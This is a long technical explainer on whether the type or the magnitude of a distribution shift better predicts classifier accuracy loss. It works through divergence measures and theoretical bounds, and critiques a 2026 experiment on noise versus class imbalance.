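# Does the type of distribution shift matter more than its magnitude for classifier accuracy?

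## What are the type and the magnitude of a distribution shift?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later runs on. A network that learned to recognise animals from well-lit photographs may later be used on blurred phone pictures, or in a shelter where nine in ten arrivals are cats. Classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, often lose accuracy under such a shift. The accuracy drop is the accuracy before the shift minus the accuracy after it, in percentage points. The type of the shift (what changed) and its magnitude (how much changed) might both help to predict this drop.

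In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) firmly concluded that type matters more than magnitude. They trained image classifiers on data with imbalanced class proportions and on data with random noise in the images. They reported that class imbalance barely reduced accuracy at shift magnitudes where noise lowered it by about 20 points. Their claim is hard to make precise because the types overlap and researchers measure magnitude in several ways that need not agree.

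### Four types of shift

Write x for an input, say an image, and y for its label. A classifier learns from pairs (x, y) that come from one joint distribution, p(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of image and label. Someone then tests it on pairs from another. *Shift Happens* (2021) counts any difference between the two joint distributions as a shift. To say what kind of shift it is, one splits the joint distribution into factors, and there are two ways to do that:

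p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(y) is the proportion of each class and p(x|y) is the distribution of images within a class, while p(x) is the distribution of images across all classes and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given an image, which a classifier tries to learn.

Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a training set might have equal numbers of cats, dogs and wild animals, while the test set has 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% wild animals. The cats look the same in both sets. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak raises the number of sick patients without changing the symptoms of the disease. The usual case of label shift is class imbalance, meaning unequal class proportions.

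Input corruption changes p(x|y) but not p(y). For example, noise, blur or compression degrades a photograph of a dog, but the label stays "dog". *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) uses the general term "conditional shift" for this. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) prefer "measurement shift" in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, because the cause is often a new scanner or camera.

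Covariate shift changes p(x) but leaves p(y|x) the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The rule linking pictures to labels is the same for both, so a classifier that had learned it exactly would still be right. Real classifiers only approximate the rule in the region of the photographs, so covariate shift can still hurt their performance, as *Shift Happens* points out.

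Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same image should now get a different label or different label probabilities. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects from several sources, in which "desk chair" means quite different things across sources.

A single shift can fit more than one of these definitions. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(y) · p(x|y), so label shift also changes p(y|x) wherever two classes overlap. For example, a smudge that could be a cat or a dog is more likely to be a cat where cats are common. If the classes never overlap, p(y|x) is 0 or 1 whatever the class proportions, so a label shift is also a covariate shift. The synthetic animal images of Khorasani and colleagues come close to this case, since the best possible classifier mislabels only 0.23% of them.

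### Why noise goes by the name of covariate shift

Papers often classify added noise as covariate shift. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) defines covariate shift as above, with p(y|x) unchanged, and applies the term to ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) uses blur, noise and dropped pixels to test covariate shift detection. Khorasani and colleagues also call noise covariate shift, although they describe it as a change in p(x|y) as well.

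The reasoning is natural enough: a noisy dog is still a dog. As long as the class remains obvious, p(y|x) stays close to 1 for "dog" and only p(x) has moved. The trouble starts when the noise hides the class. Suppose each image comes down to a single number, its brightness. Cats centre on −1 and dogs on +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are equally common. A reading of 0.5 then means a dog with probability 98%. Now add random noise that widens each class to a standard deviation of 1. The same reading of 0.5 means a dog with probability 73%. Nobody relabelled anything, and p(y|x) changed. (The best cut-off is still 0, as it happens, but accuracy at that cut-off falls from 97.7% to 84.1%.)

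Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) proved the same effect for a related problem in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They studied data in which some values are replaced by zero without being flagged, at rates that differ between training and testing, and showed that this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. In their simplest example, two features carry the same signal. The first is nearly always missing in training and the second is nearly always missing in testing, so the best linear predictor learns to rely on the second feature alone and does no better at test time than guessing the average. If the model is also told which values are missing, the problem becomes an ordinary covariate shift. Their setting is regression on numeric features, not image noise, but the same mechanism occurs in images. A black pixel may be dark fur or a dead sensor, and p(y|x) depends on how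 often each occurs.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) note in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* that p(y|x) under the training distribution is undefined at inputs with zero probability in training. Heavily speckled photographs may be such inputs, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether the noise preserved p(y|x). "Input corruption" is the safer name because it describes only what the experimenter did, which was to alter the images and keep the labels.

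### Shifting the test data or the training data

Two experimental designs go by the name of distribution shift, and papers seldom stop to say which one they mean.

In a test-time design, the classifier learns from the baseline data and then stays fixed while the test set changes, like a deployed system whose surroundings change. Schneider and colleagues took networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on corrupted ones. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, did the same with synthetic images that gradually move further from the training set.

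Khorasani and colleagues shifted the training data instead of the test data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 (a standard image network, here pretrained on ImageNet) on each shifted set of 5,000 images, then tested every classifier on the same 2,000 clean images. With the heaviest noise, the network scored 98% on held-out noisy images and 77% on clean ones, averaged over three runs that varied widely. Their 20-point loss is therefore the drop in accuracy when a network trained on noisy images is tested on clean ones. A network trained on clean images and tested on noisy ones might lose more or less.

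Class imbalance also has different effects in test data and training data. When only the mix of classes in the test data changes, a fixed classifier's error rate within each class stays the same, and its overall accuracy is the average of its per-class accuracies, weighted by the new mix. Training on an imbalanced mix changes the classifier itself, because it has fewer examples of the rare classes to learn from and can reduce its training error by predicting the common class more often.

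### Seven measures of magnitude

Let p be the baseline distribution and q the shifted one, whether the shift is in the training data or the test data. The usual measures of the distance between p and q differ in what they require and what they leave out.

| Measure | What it computes | What it needs | What it does not register |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average of ln(q/p) over examples from q, in nats | Both densities | Whether the change affects anything the classifier uses |
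| Total variation (TV) | Largest difference in probability that p and q give to any one event | Both densities | How far apart two distributions lie once they no longer overlap; it stops at 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | Least average distance that probability must travel to turn p into q | Samples, and a distance between examples | Whether the travel crosses a class boundary |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Largest gap between the averages of a function under p and q, over a family of functions that a kernel (a similarity formula) fixes | Samples and a kernel | Differences that the kernel smooths away |
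| Fréchet distance | Gap between the means and covariances of network features | Features of both image sets | Everything beyond means and covariances |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average distance from each shifted image to the closest baseline image | Samples, and a distance between images | How common each sort of image is |
| Second-classifier accuracy | How often a separate classifier tells which set an example came from | Samples or features | Differences that this classifier fails to learn |

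KL divergence is the most common choice in theory but the most awkward in practice, because the probability densities of photographs are unknown. Khorasani and colleagues avoided this problem by generating images with normalizing flows, which are generative models that turn random numbers into images through an invertible function, so the density of every image can be computed exactly. KL also depends on direction. In the brightness example, it is 0.81 nats from noisy to clean and 0.32 nats from clean to noisy. "The KL between training and test data" can therefore refer to different numbers in a training-time study and a test-time study. KL is also infinite whenever q puts any probability where p puts none.

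KL, on the other hand, stays the same under any invertible change of variables, including rescaling, as *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) notes. Wasserstein distance depends on the units, so recording brightness on a scale a hundred times finer makes the distance a hundred times larger, even though the pictures are the same. Researchers therefore usually normalize before computing it, and often use a network's features instead of pixels. Schneider and colleagues, for instance, computed it from the means and covariances of activations inside the network, assuming that these describe the distributions completely. Fréchet distance relies on the same simplification.

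Total variation (TV) is related to the accuracy of the second classifier. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, explain that TV = 2(a − ½), where a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling apart equal numbers of examples from p and q. A real classifier may be less accurate than that, so it gives only a lower bound. Theirs scored 49.9%, 53.1% and 64.9% in three synthetic comparisons, which puts the TV at no less than roughly 0, 0.06 and 0.30 (give or take sampling error). The p-value for MMD was 0.016 in both the second and third comparisons, although the third difference was far larger, so a p-value is evidence that some shift exists but a poor guide to its size.

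Some measures combine different types of shift. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) adjusted an image generator so that six kinds of wild animal appeared equally often, and the Fréchet distance to the real photographs rose from 15.9 to 21.0. The paper notes that this distance is sensitive to class proportions, so a high value may mean bad images or just a different mix of animals. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, can miss a change in class proportions. If the baseline set contains plenty of every class, all the images in a test set that is 70% cats have close neighbours, so the measured shift is small. Friedman and Chowers accept a similar limit when they define shift intensity as the share of the shifted distribution's range that lies outside the training range. They acknowledge that this ignores density and argue that image sets are diverse enough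 for this not to matter much, but it matters a great deal for label shift.

Any measure of shift magnitude that uses only the images is zero when a concept shift leaves the images unchanged, no matter how many labels it changes.

The size of a shift could be defined by the harm it does. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) defines shift as the rise in the model's expected loss from one dataset to the other. This suits the paper's purpose but is useless for this question, because two shifts of equal size would then do equal harm by definition.

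### How the KL divergence splits

KL has one property that ties type to magnitude. The chain rule splits the divergence between the joint distributions into two parts:

KL(q(x, y) ‖ p(x, y)) = KL(q(y) ‖ p(y)) + Σ_y q(y) · KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y))

The first part is the KL divergence between the original and shifted class proportions. The second is the KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions of inputs within each class, averaged over classes and weighted by the shifted class proportions.

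Label shift changes only the label part. Going from three equal classes to a 70/20/10 split gives a label part of 0.7 ln 2.1 + 0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.3, or about 0.30 nats, and a within-class part of zero. Input corruption changes only the within-class part, which accounts for all 0.81 nats in the brightness example. When both occur at once, the two parts add. Covariate shift and concept shift usually change the within-class part and may also change the label part. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023)MATCHES this distinction by separating "pure" covariate shift, where the class proportions stay the same, from "mixed" covariate shift, where they change.

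For those two types, the natural split starts with the inputs. Federici and colleagues write the total shift as covariate shift, which is the change in p(x), plus concept shift, which is the average change in p(y|x). They use mutual information, which is related to KL, and *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends the formula from two datasets to many. Both splits are correct, but they can describe the same event differently. For example, noise that hides the class is entirely within-class change in the first split but partly concept shift in the second.

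Some studies report only the label part of the KL, called the label-marginal KL or KL_y. It is easy to compute, but it does not measure changes in the images, as Khorasani and colleagues note when they define it. If the baseline has K equally common classes, the label part is at most ln K, which is 1.10 nats for three classes, while the within-class part has no upper limit. A matched comparison sets two types of shift to the same value of one measure and compares the accuracy lost. In KL, a matched comparison with label shift is therefore possible only up to the label part's maximum.

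### Three things "type matters more" could mean

The weakest claim is that two shifts of equal size can reduce accuracy by different amounts. One example is enough to prove it. Khorasani and colleagues make this claim, writing that the same KL divergence leads to very different outcomes depending on where the shift occurs.

A second claim is that, across many shifts, type explains more of the variation in accuracy than magnitude does. In one analysis, a straight line fitted from KL divergence to accuracy drop explained only about 4% of the variation, which suggests that magnitude matters little. But how much type explains has to be measured separately. Both figures also depend on which shifts are included. Magnitude will explain nearly all the variation in a study that tests one type of shift at twenty magnitudes, while type will explain nearly all of it in a study that tests twenty types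 at the same magnitude.

The strongest claim is that one named type of shift is always worse than another at equal size. Khorasani and colleagues come close to this in their discussion, where they call a change in p(x|y) "far more damaging" than a change in p(y) at comparable KL. A single pair of shifts in the opposite order would refute a strict ranking, but not the weakest claim. Even a ranking without exceptions could matter little, for example if noise lowered accuracy by one point more than imbalance at every size, while differences in size changed accuracy by forty points.

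## Can two shifts of equal size cost different amounts of accuracy?

Basic probability theory shows that two shifts of equal size can change accuracy by different amounts. For a classifier that stays fixed while the test data change, the size of a shift limits how much accuracy can drop. The actual drop may be far below that limit, and accuracy may even improve.

### The most that a shift can cost

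A fixed classifier gets some pairs (x, y) right and others wrong. Call the set of wrong pairs the mistake region, M. The classifier's error rate is p(M) on the baseline data and q(M) on the shifted data, so

accuracy drop = q(M) − p(M)

The probabilities of landing in M under p and q, like those of any event, differ by at most TV, so the drop in accuracy cannot exceed TV. If the TV between the joint distributions is 0.2, no classifier can lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

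Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends this to KL divergence:

accuracy drop ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL of 0.293 nats therefore allows a drop of up to 38 points. In the other direction, a drop of 20.75 points, about what Khorasani and colleagues reported for noise, needs at least 2 × 0.2075² = 0.086 nats. At 2 nats the ceiling reaches 100 points, and above that Pinsker's inequality rules nothing out. (The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), does better at large divergences, but at 2 nats it still allows 93 points.)

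The ceiling is often loose. In the brightness example, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, but the TV of 0.32 allows a drop of up to 32 points. Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, and it gives a ceiling of 40 points from the smaller KL (also 0.32, by coincidence) or 64 from the larger (0.81).

All of this concerns one classifier on two test distributions. If two networks are trained on different data and tested on the same set, the TV between the training distributions does not limit their accuracy gap in this way, because a small change in training data may greatly change the resulting network. The limit does apply to a single network from Khorasani and colleagues' experiment. If its accuracy drops by about 20 points between noisy and clean images, the TV between those two distributions must be at least about 0.2.

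### Moving the same distance in two directions

Suppose each input is a point in the plane and belongs to one of two equally common classes, A and B. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud with unit variance, with A centred at (−2, 0) and B at (2, 0). The classifier predicts B whenever the horizontal coordinate is positive, and A otherwise. It misclassifies a point only if the point lies more than two standard deviations from its class centre towards the boundary, so accuracy is 97.7%.

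If every point moves up by 2 and keeps its label, no point crosses the boundary and accuracy stays at 97.7%. If every point moves right by 2 instead, the classifier mislabels half of class A, now centred on 0, and almost none of class B, now centred on 4. Accuracy falls to 75.0%.

The two moves are equally large. The KL divergence between two unit-variance Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centres, which gives 2 nats for each class and 2 nats for the joint distribution. Because the clouds are round, the direction of the move doesn't affect the KL divergence, the TV distance or the Wasserstein distance.

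| Move | KL (nats) | TV | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 97.7% |
| Up by 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 10 | 97.7% |
| Diagonally, up and right, by 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 86.0% |
| Right by 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 92.0% |
| Right by 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 75.0% |
| Right by 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 4 | 51.1% |

The size of a shift strongly affects accuracy for rightward moves but has no effect for upward ones. Comparing sizes across directions can be very misleading, because a rightward move of half a nat lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, while an upward move of 50 nats does not lower it.

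TV is even more misleading when it is computed only on the inputs. In the rightward move, class A shifts partly into the space that class B left, so the move looks smaller than it is if the labels are ignored. The TV between the input distributions is 0.53 for the rightward move and 0.68 for the upward one, so the harmless upward move appears to be the larger shift.

Both moves are input corruption, because they keep the class proportions and displace the inputs within each class. They are also the same size, so type at this level and size together don't explain the 22.7-point gap in accuracy. The split that starts with the inputs, p(x)p(y|x), distinguishes the two moves. The upward move is a pure covariate shift because it leaves p(y|x) unchanged. The rightward move changes p(y|x). For example, a point at 1 on the horizontal axis belonged to class B with probability 98% before the move,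 and belongs to class A with the same probability after it.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the classifier, so the change in p(y|x) alone doesn't explain it. A classifier that predicts B when the sum of the two coordinates is positive has an accuracy of 92.1% on the baseline data and 74.9% after either move. The upward move is the same covariate shift as before, but with this classifier it lowers accuracy by 17 points.

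### Probability has to enter the mistake region to do harm

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, gave a formula that accounts for these differences. They study prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic tables and then classify the rows of a new table without retraining. The formula itself holds for any fixed classifier:

accuracy drop = E_p[(r − 1) · ℓ]

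Here r is the density ratio q/p, ℓ is 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 where it is right, and E_p is the average over the baseline data. r − 1 is positive where the shift adds probability and negative where it removes some. Because ℓ is zero wherever the classifier is right, the expression gives the probability that enters the mistake region minus the probability that leaves it. This equals the earlier q(M) − p(M) exactly, as long as q puts no probability where p puts none.

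In the plane, a TV of 0.68 means that turning the original distribution into either shifted one requires moving at least 68% of the probability. The rightward move raises the probability in the mistake region by 22.7 percentage points, while the upward move leaves it unchanged.

Two shifts of the same type and size can also change accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40% of blurry photographs and 2% of sharp ones, and the baseline data contain equal numbers of each. If the blurry share rises to 80%, accuracy drops by 11.4 points. If it falls to 20%, accuracy rises by 11.4 points. Both are covariate shifts as long as only the mix of photographs changes, and both have a TV of 0.3 and a KL of 0.19 nats. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar pair of shifts in one dimension, and some of their real datasets show the same reversal.

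They also derive a ceiling from the formula, but their ceiling of 2·TV is twice as high as it needs to be. Any probability that M gains must be lost elsewhere, so M's probability can rise by at most TV. For the same reason, the case in which they say their ceiling is reached can occur only if the two distributions are identical.

The formula also implies that a shift can raise accuracy by no more than the baseline error. A classifier that is wrong 2.3% of the time can gain at most 2.3 points, though it can lose far more. If r never exceeds R, the error rate can grow to at most R times its baseline. For example, when the label distribution shifts from three equal classes to 70/20/10, r is at most 2.1, so a fixed classifier with 2% error on the balanced data has at most 4.2% error on the shifted data. The TV of 0.37 alone would allow accuracy to drop by 37 points.

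Input noise has no such restriction because it can move a lot of probability to images that rarely occurred before. The type of a shift therefore limits the values that r can take, which is the best theoretical reason to expect type to matter. However, the restriction protects accurate classifiers much better than poor ones. At 30% baseline error, the same limit is 63%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well a detector without test labels could distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. The detector briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new data, then checks how well the network still fits some labelled baseline examples. They applied two shifts, matched in feature-space size, to a two-dimensional Gaussian problem. One rotated the class boundary, which hurts accuracy, and the other slid the inputs along the boundary, which does not. A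 slide of 0.7 standard deviations was barely detectable, but the detector flagged slides of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations even though they were harmless. It responds to changes anywhere in feature space, while the accuracy drop depends only on changes in the mistake region.

### Distances that take the classifier into account

If only some regions matter, a distance between distributions could be limited to those regions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) used such a distance in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They began with a bound that adds twice the TV between the input distributions to the change in the labelling rule, and they found two faults with it. TV cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it covers every possible region, including regions that no classifier of the kind in use could get wrong.

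Their replacement starts from a family of classifiers, H, such as all straight lines. For any two members of the family, one can ask how often they disagree on the baseline inputs and how often on the shifted inputs. The HΔH-divergence, d, is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, apart from a term for sampling error,

error on q ≤ error on p + d/2 + λ

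where λ is the smallest combined error, on p and q together, that a single member of the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h be the classifier in use and h* the one that achieves λ. On the shifted data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most d/2 higher than on the baseline data. On the baseline data, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

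Suppose H contains only vertical boundaries in the plane. The upward move does not change how often two vertical boundaries disagree, so d is zero, and the bound on the error is 6.8% (the actual error is 2.3%). For the rightward move, d/2 is 0.34 and λ is 0.16, and the bound is 52% (the actual error is 25%). The bounds are loose, but they rank the two moves correctly, unlike KL and TV.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if the best shared classifier is bad, and λ is therefore large, aligning the input distributions cannot make the error on the shifted data small. Computing λ requires labels from the shifted data, whereas d needs only unlabelled inputs. So even in this theory, part of the harm comes from a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, which d does not measure.

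### When the training data are the shifted ones

Another set of results concerns how much a learner can gain from training data that differ from the test data. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, summarise the difference in a number they call the transfer exponent, γ. It is based on the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to a small ball around a typical test input. If the training probability stays in proportion to the test probability as the ball shrinks, γ is 0 and the training data are about as useful as they could be. If the training probability shrinks faster by a factor of the radius to the power γ, training examples are scarce where the learner needs them. If some test inputs have no training data near them, γ is infinite.

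Their exponent, γ, depends only on the density of training data around test inputs, not on the classifier, but it still differs sharply from the usual measures. Suppose the training inputs fill a cube evenly and the test inputs lie on a flat plane through it. The plane has no volume, so the TV is 1 and the KL from test to training is infinite. Yet γ is only 1, and a learner can make good progress from the cube alone. If the training inputs lie on the plane and the test inputs fill the cube, γ is infinite. TV is the same in both directions, so it doesn't capture this difference.

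Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, do build in the family of classifiers. Their exponent ρ compares excess errors, meaning the error of a classifier above that of the best one in the family. It is the smallest number for which

C · (excess error in training) ≥ (excess error in testing)^ρ

holds for every classifier in the family, with some moderate constant C. With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a classifier within 1% of the best on the training distribution is also within 1% of the best on the test distribution. With ρ = 2, it may be as much as 10% away.

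In one of their examples, the training and test inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre but different radii. The classifiers have flat boundaries that pass through that centre. KL is infinite because the spheres don't overlap. But these classifiers give the same answer when an input moves directly towards or away from the centre, so ρ is 1 and the shift doesn't reduce accuracy.

Another example shows that distances of the kind Ben-David and colleagues use can also be too pessimistic. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is ½. A learner's excess error in testing is at most twice its excess error in training, and both shrink towards zero as the training data grow. Yet a distance based on classifier errors comes to ¼, which suggests that a quarter of the test cases could be misclassified however much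 training data there is.

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets ρ in terms of effective sample size, so that n training examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) examples from the test distribution. With ρ = 2, 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 100 test examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe also describe cases with ρ below 1, where a classifier learns faster from shifted training data than it would from test data, for instance because the training data cluster around the class boundary.

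These results concern the best possible learner and hold only up to constant factors. Most of them also assume that the same classifier in the family is best for both distributions. They do not predict how many points of accuracy a particular network trained on 5,000 images will lose.

### Does a better distance restore the importance of magnitude?

A defender of magnitude can reply that KL and TV are the wrong measures. For classifiers with vertical boundaries, the HΔH-divergence gives the upward move a size of zero, so the example no longer shows equal shifts with unequal losses of accuracy. The reply has some force because the divergence is computed from unlabelled inputs, so it predicts harm without assuming it.

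But this success depended on a convenient choice of family. If H contains all straight lines instead of only vertical ones, d/2 is 0.68 for the upward move, because a horizontal line halfway up separates the old inputs from the new ones as well as any boundary can. For the rightward move, d/2 is at most 0.53, the TV between the inputs. The harmless upward move is again the larger, although the classifier in use has not changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise finds that the divergence between the same two datasets changes when it switches from linear support vector machines to nonlinear ones. A deep network belongs to a family that can mark out almost any region, so its HΔH-divergence is likely to be close to TV.

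*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an even narrower distance, the disparity discrepancy, which gives a tighter bound by keeping the classifier in use fixed and comparing it with the worst second classifier. If the second classifier can be any straight line, though, the upward move still has a positive size, because a tilted line can agree with the classifier in use on most of the old inputs and disagree with it on many of the raised ones.

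The last step would be to consider only M, the region where the classifier in use makes mistakes. The distance is then |q(M) − p(M)|, which is the absolute change in accuracy. Magnitude then predicts harm perfectly, but only by definition, as with the measure that Jeon and colleagues use.

Some distances between TV and this limit may be useful, and may predict the accuracy losses of one known classifier well, but most people don't compute them. *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that the theory uses distances built on classifiers, while practical algorithms use general ones such as MMD and Wasserstein distance. A classifier-based distance also makes "equal size" depend on the classifier. The upward and rightward moves are equal for the diagonal classifier and classifiers parallel to it, but very unequal for the vertical one, so an experimenter who wanted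 a matched comparison would have to match the shifts again for every network.

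## Did the 2026 experiment with known densities compare noise and class imbalance at equal divergence?

Khorasani and colleagues presented class imbalance and image noise as shifts of comparable KL divergence, but the two were far from equal. Their reported KL values measure only the change in class proportions, so a training set with balanced classes and heavy noise has a reported KL of about 0.0001 nats, the same as a set with no added noise. The true divergence of the noisy sets was probably at least hundreds of times larger than that of the most imbalanced set. The results are still useful, but they support a different claim from the one in the abstract.

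### Images with a computable density

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers. Normalizing flows, which Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker review in *Normalizing Flows* (2019), learn an invertible function f that turns such an image x into an equally long list of numbers, z. Training adjusts f until the lists look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. To generate an image, one draws a random z and runs f backwards. The density of any image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

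p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J_f(x)|

Here p_Z is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f stretches a small region to twice its volume, the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at f(x).

Computing the determinant of a matrix with 196,608 rows would be infeasible for most functions. Khorasani and colleagues used TarFlow, a flow that Zhai, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024). It cuts an image into patches and goes through them in order, shifting and rescaling each patch by amounts that depend only on the earlier patches. This makes the matrix triangular, so the determinant is the product of the rescaling factors. TarFlow does this eight times and reverses the order of the patches between passes.

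The training images came from AFHQ, which has about 15,000 animal faces in three classes: cat, dog and wild. The wild class contains lions, tigers, foxes, wolves, cheetahs and leopards, according to *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. Khorasani and colleagues write that they trained one flow per class, but they may have used one network for all three. Their listed settings match those of the single network that Zhai and colleagues trained on AFHQ, which takes the class as an extra input. Either method gives a density p(x|y) for each class, and Bayes' rule turns the three densities into the probability of each class for any image.

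*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) had already used flows to find the lowest error that any classifier could reach. An invertible function leaves that error unchanged, so one can compute the error on simple distributions of z instead of on images.

The densities are exact only for the generated images, which imitate real photographs imperfectly. Khorasani and colleagues found a close generated neighbour for 90% of the real images, but the generated images were smoother, with 56–69% of the real images' variance in pixel-level texture. They acknowledge this and describe their images as a synthetic world, not nature.

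### Ten training sets and one test set

Khorasani and colleagues built ten kinds of training set from a fixed pool of generated images. For each one, they chose a class mix and a noise level, drew 5,000 images in those proportions, and added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is about 6 of the 255 grey-level steps, and 0.15 is about 19. They clipped values that fell outside this range to the nearest limit.

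They then fine-tuned the ResNet-50 for 40 epochs on four-fifths of the images, kept the rest for validation, and tested every network on the same 2,000 images without added noise. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, which changed both the images drawn and the course of training.

| Class mix (%) | Added noise | KL_y (nats) | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy drop (points) | Validation accuracy on shifted images (%) |
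|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/33/34 | none | 0.0001 | 97.67 ± 0.10 | 0 | 98.20 |
| 40/35/25 | none | 0.018 | 97.58 ± 0.10 | 0.08 | 98.10 |
| 50/30/20 | none | 0.070 | 97.45 ± 0.13 | 0.22 | 98.40 |
| 60/25/15 | none | 0.158 | 97.40 ± 0.09 | 0.27 | 98.70 |
| 70/20/10 | none | 0.293 | 97.38 ± 0.20 | 0.28 | 98.80 |
| 33/33/34 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 97.58 ± 0.12 | 0.08 | 98.13 |
| 33/33/34 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 95.70 ± 0.87 | 1.97 | 98.00 |
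| 33/33/34 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 76.92 ± 13.02 | 20.75 | 98.03 |
| 50/30/20 | 0.05 | 0.070 | 97.03 ± 0.38 | 0.63 | 98.80 |
| 70/20/10 | 0.10 | 0.293 | 95.65 ± 1.03 | 2.02 | 99.27 |

(Some drops differ by 0.01 from the difference between the rounded accuracies.)

Class imbalance barely reduced accuracy. Even at 70/20/10, the networks made only five or six more mistakes on the 2,000 test images than the baseline networks did. Noise of 0.05 had an even smaller effect, but noise of 0.10 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, and noise of 0.15 lowered it by more than twenty.

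The loss is real, but the twenty-point estimate is imprecise. With three runs and a standard deviation of 13 points, the standard error of the mean is 7.5 points, so another three runs might well average a loss of 10 points or 30. One bad run can't explain the loss, though. If the standard deviation is the usual sample one, none of the three runs can have scored above 92%, because a higher score would imply a larger standard deviation, so every run lost at least 5.7 points.

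The two mixtures give no clear sign that imbalance and noise make each other's effects worse. Adding the separate losses predicts a drop of 0.30 points for the milder mixture and 2.25 for the stronger one. The actual drops were 0.63 and 2.02, and both differences are within the spread between seeds.

Khorasani and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that noise destroys the features the network has learned, whereas under class imbalance those features still separate the classes. They also fitted a straight line from KL divergence to accuracy drop, which accounted for only about 4% of the variation (R² = 0.042). They concluded that overall divergence does not predict robustness, and they recommend that robustness evaluations describe what shifted as well as how much. This would have been strong evidence if the KL values had covered the whole shift, because two shifts of similar size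 would then have produced accuracy losses twenty points apart.

### The reported divergence leaves out the noise

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two joint distributions is a label part plus a within-class part. The appendix to the paper gives the formula behind the reported values:

KL_y = Σ_k π_k · ln(π_k / (1/3))

where π_k is the share of class k in the shifted training set. Only class shares enter this formula. The baseline and the three balanced noise configurations all have the same KL_y, 0.000127 nats on average, which is no more than the luck of the draw produces in 5,000 images.

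In the main text, however, Khorasani and colleagues write that noise of 0.15 produces a "comparable KL divergence" to class imbalance, whose values range from 0.018 to 0.293, and that they computed the divergence from the log-density of the images under both distributions. This contradicts the appendix, where they write that KL_y is insensitive to noise when the classes are balanced, so they always report the noise level next to it.

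The experiment's accuracy figures confirm that 0.000127 nats cannot be the full divergence. The networks trained with noise of 0.15 scored 98.03% on noisy validation images and 76.92% on the test images, a gap of 21 points. By Pinsker's inequality, a fixed classifier's accuracy can differ by at most 0.8 points between two distributions with a divergence of 0.000127 nats.

The calculation lacks the density of a noisy image because the flow gives only the density of an image before the noise is added. Computing the missing density would require averaging over every noise-free image that the noise could have turned into the noisy one, and no simple formula does this. One workaround is to train a separate flow on samples from each distribution and compare the log-densities, as *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators* (2025) does for an unrelated problem. The same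 paper warns that such estimates can be oversensitive to the tails of a distribution if the samples cover them poorly.

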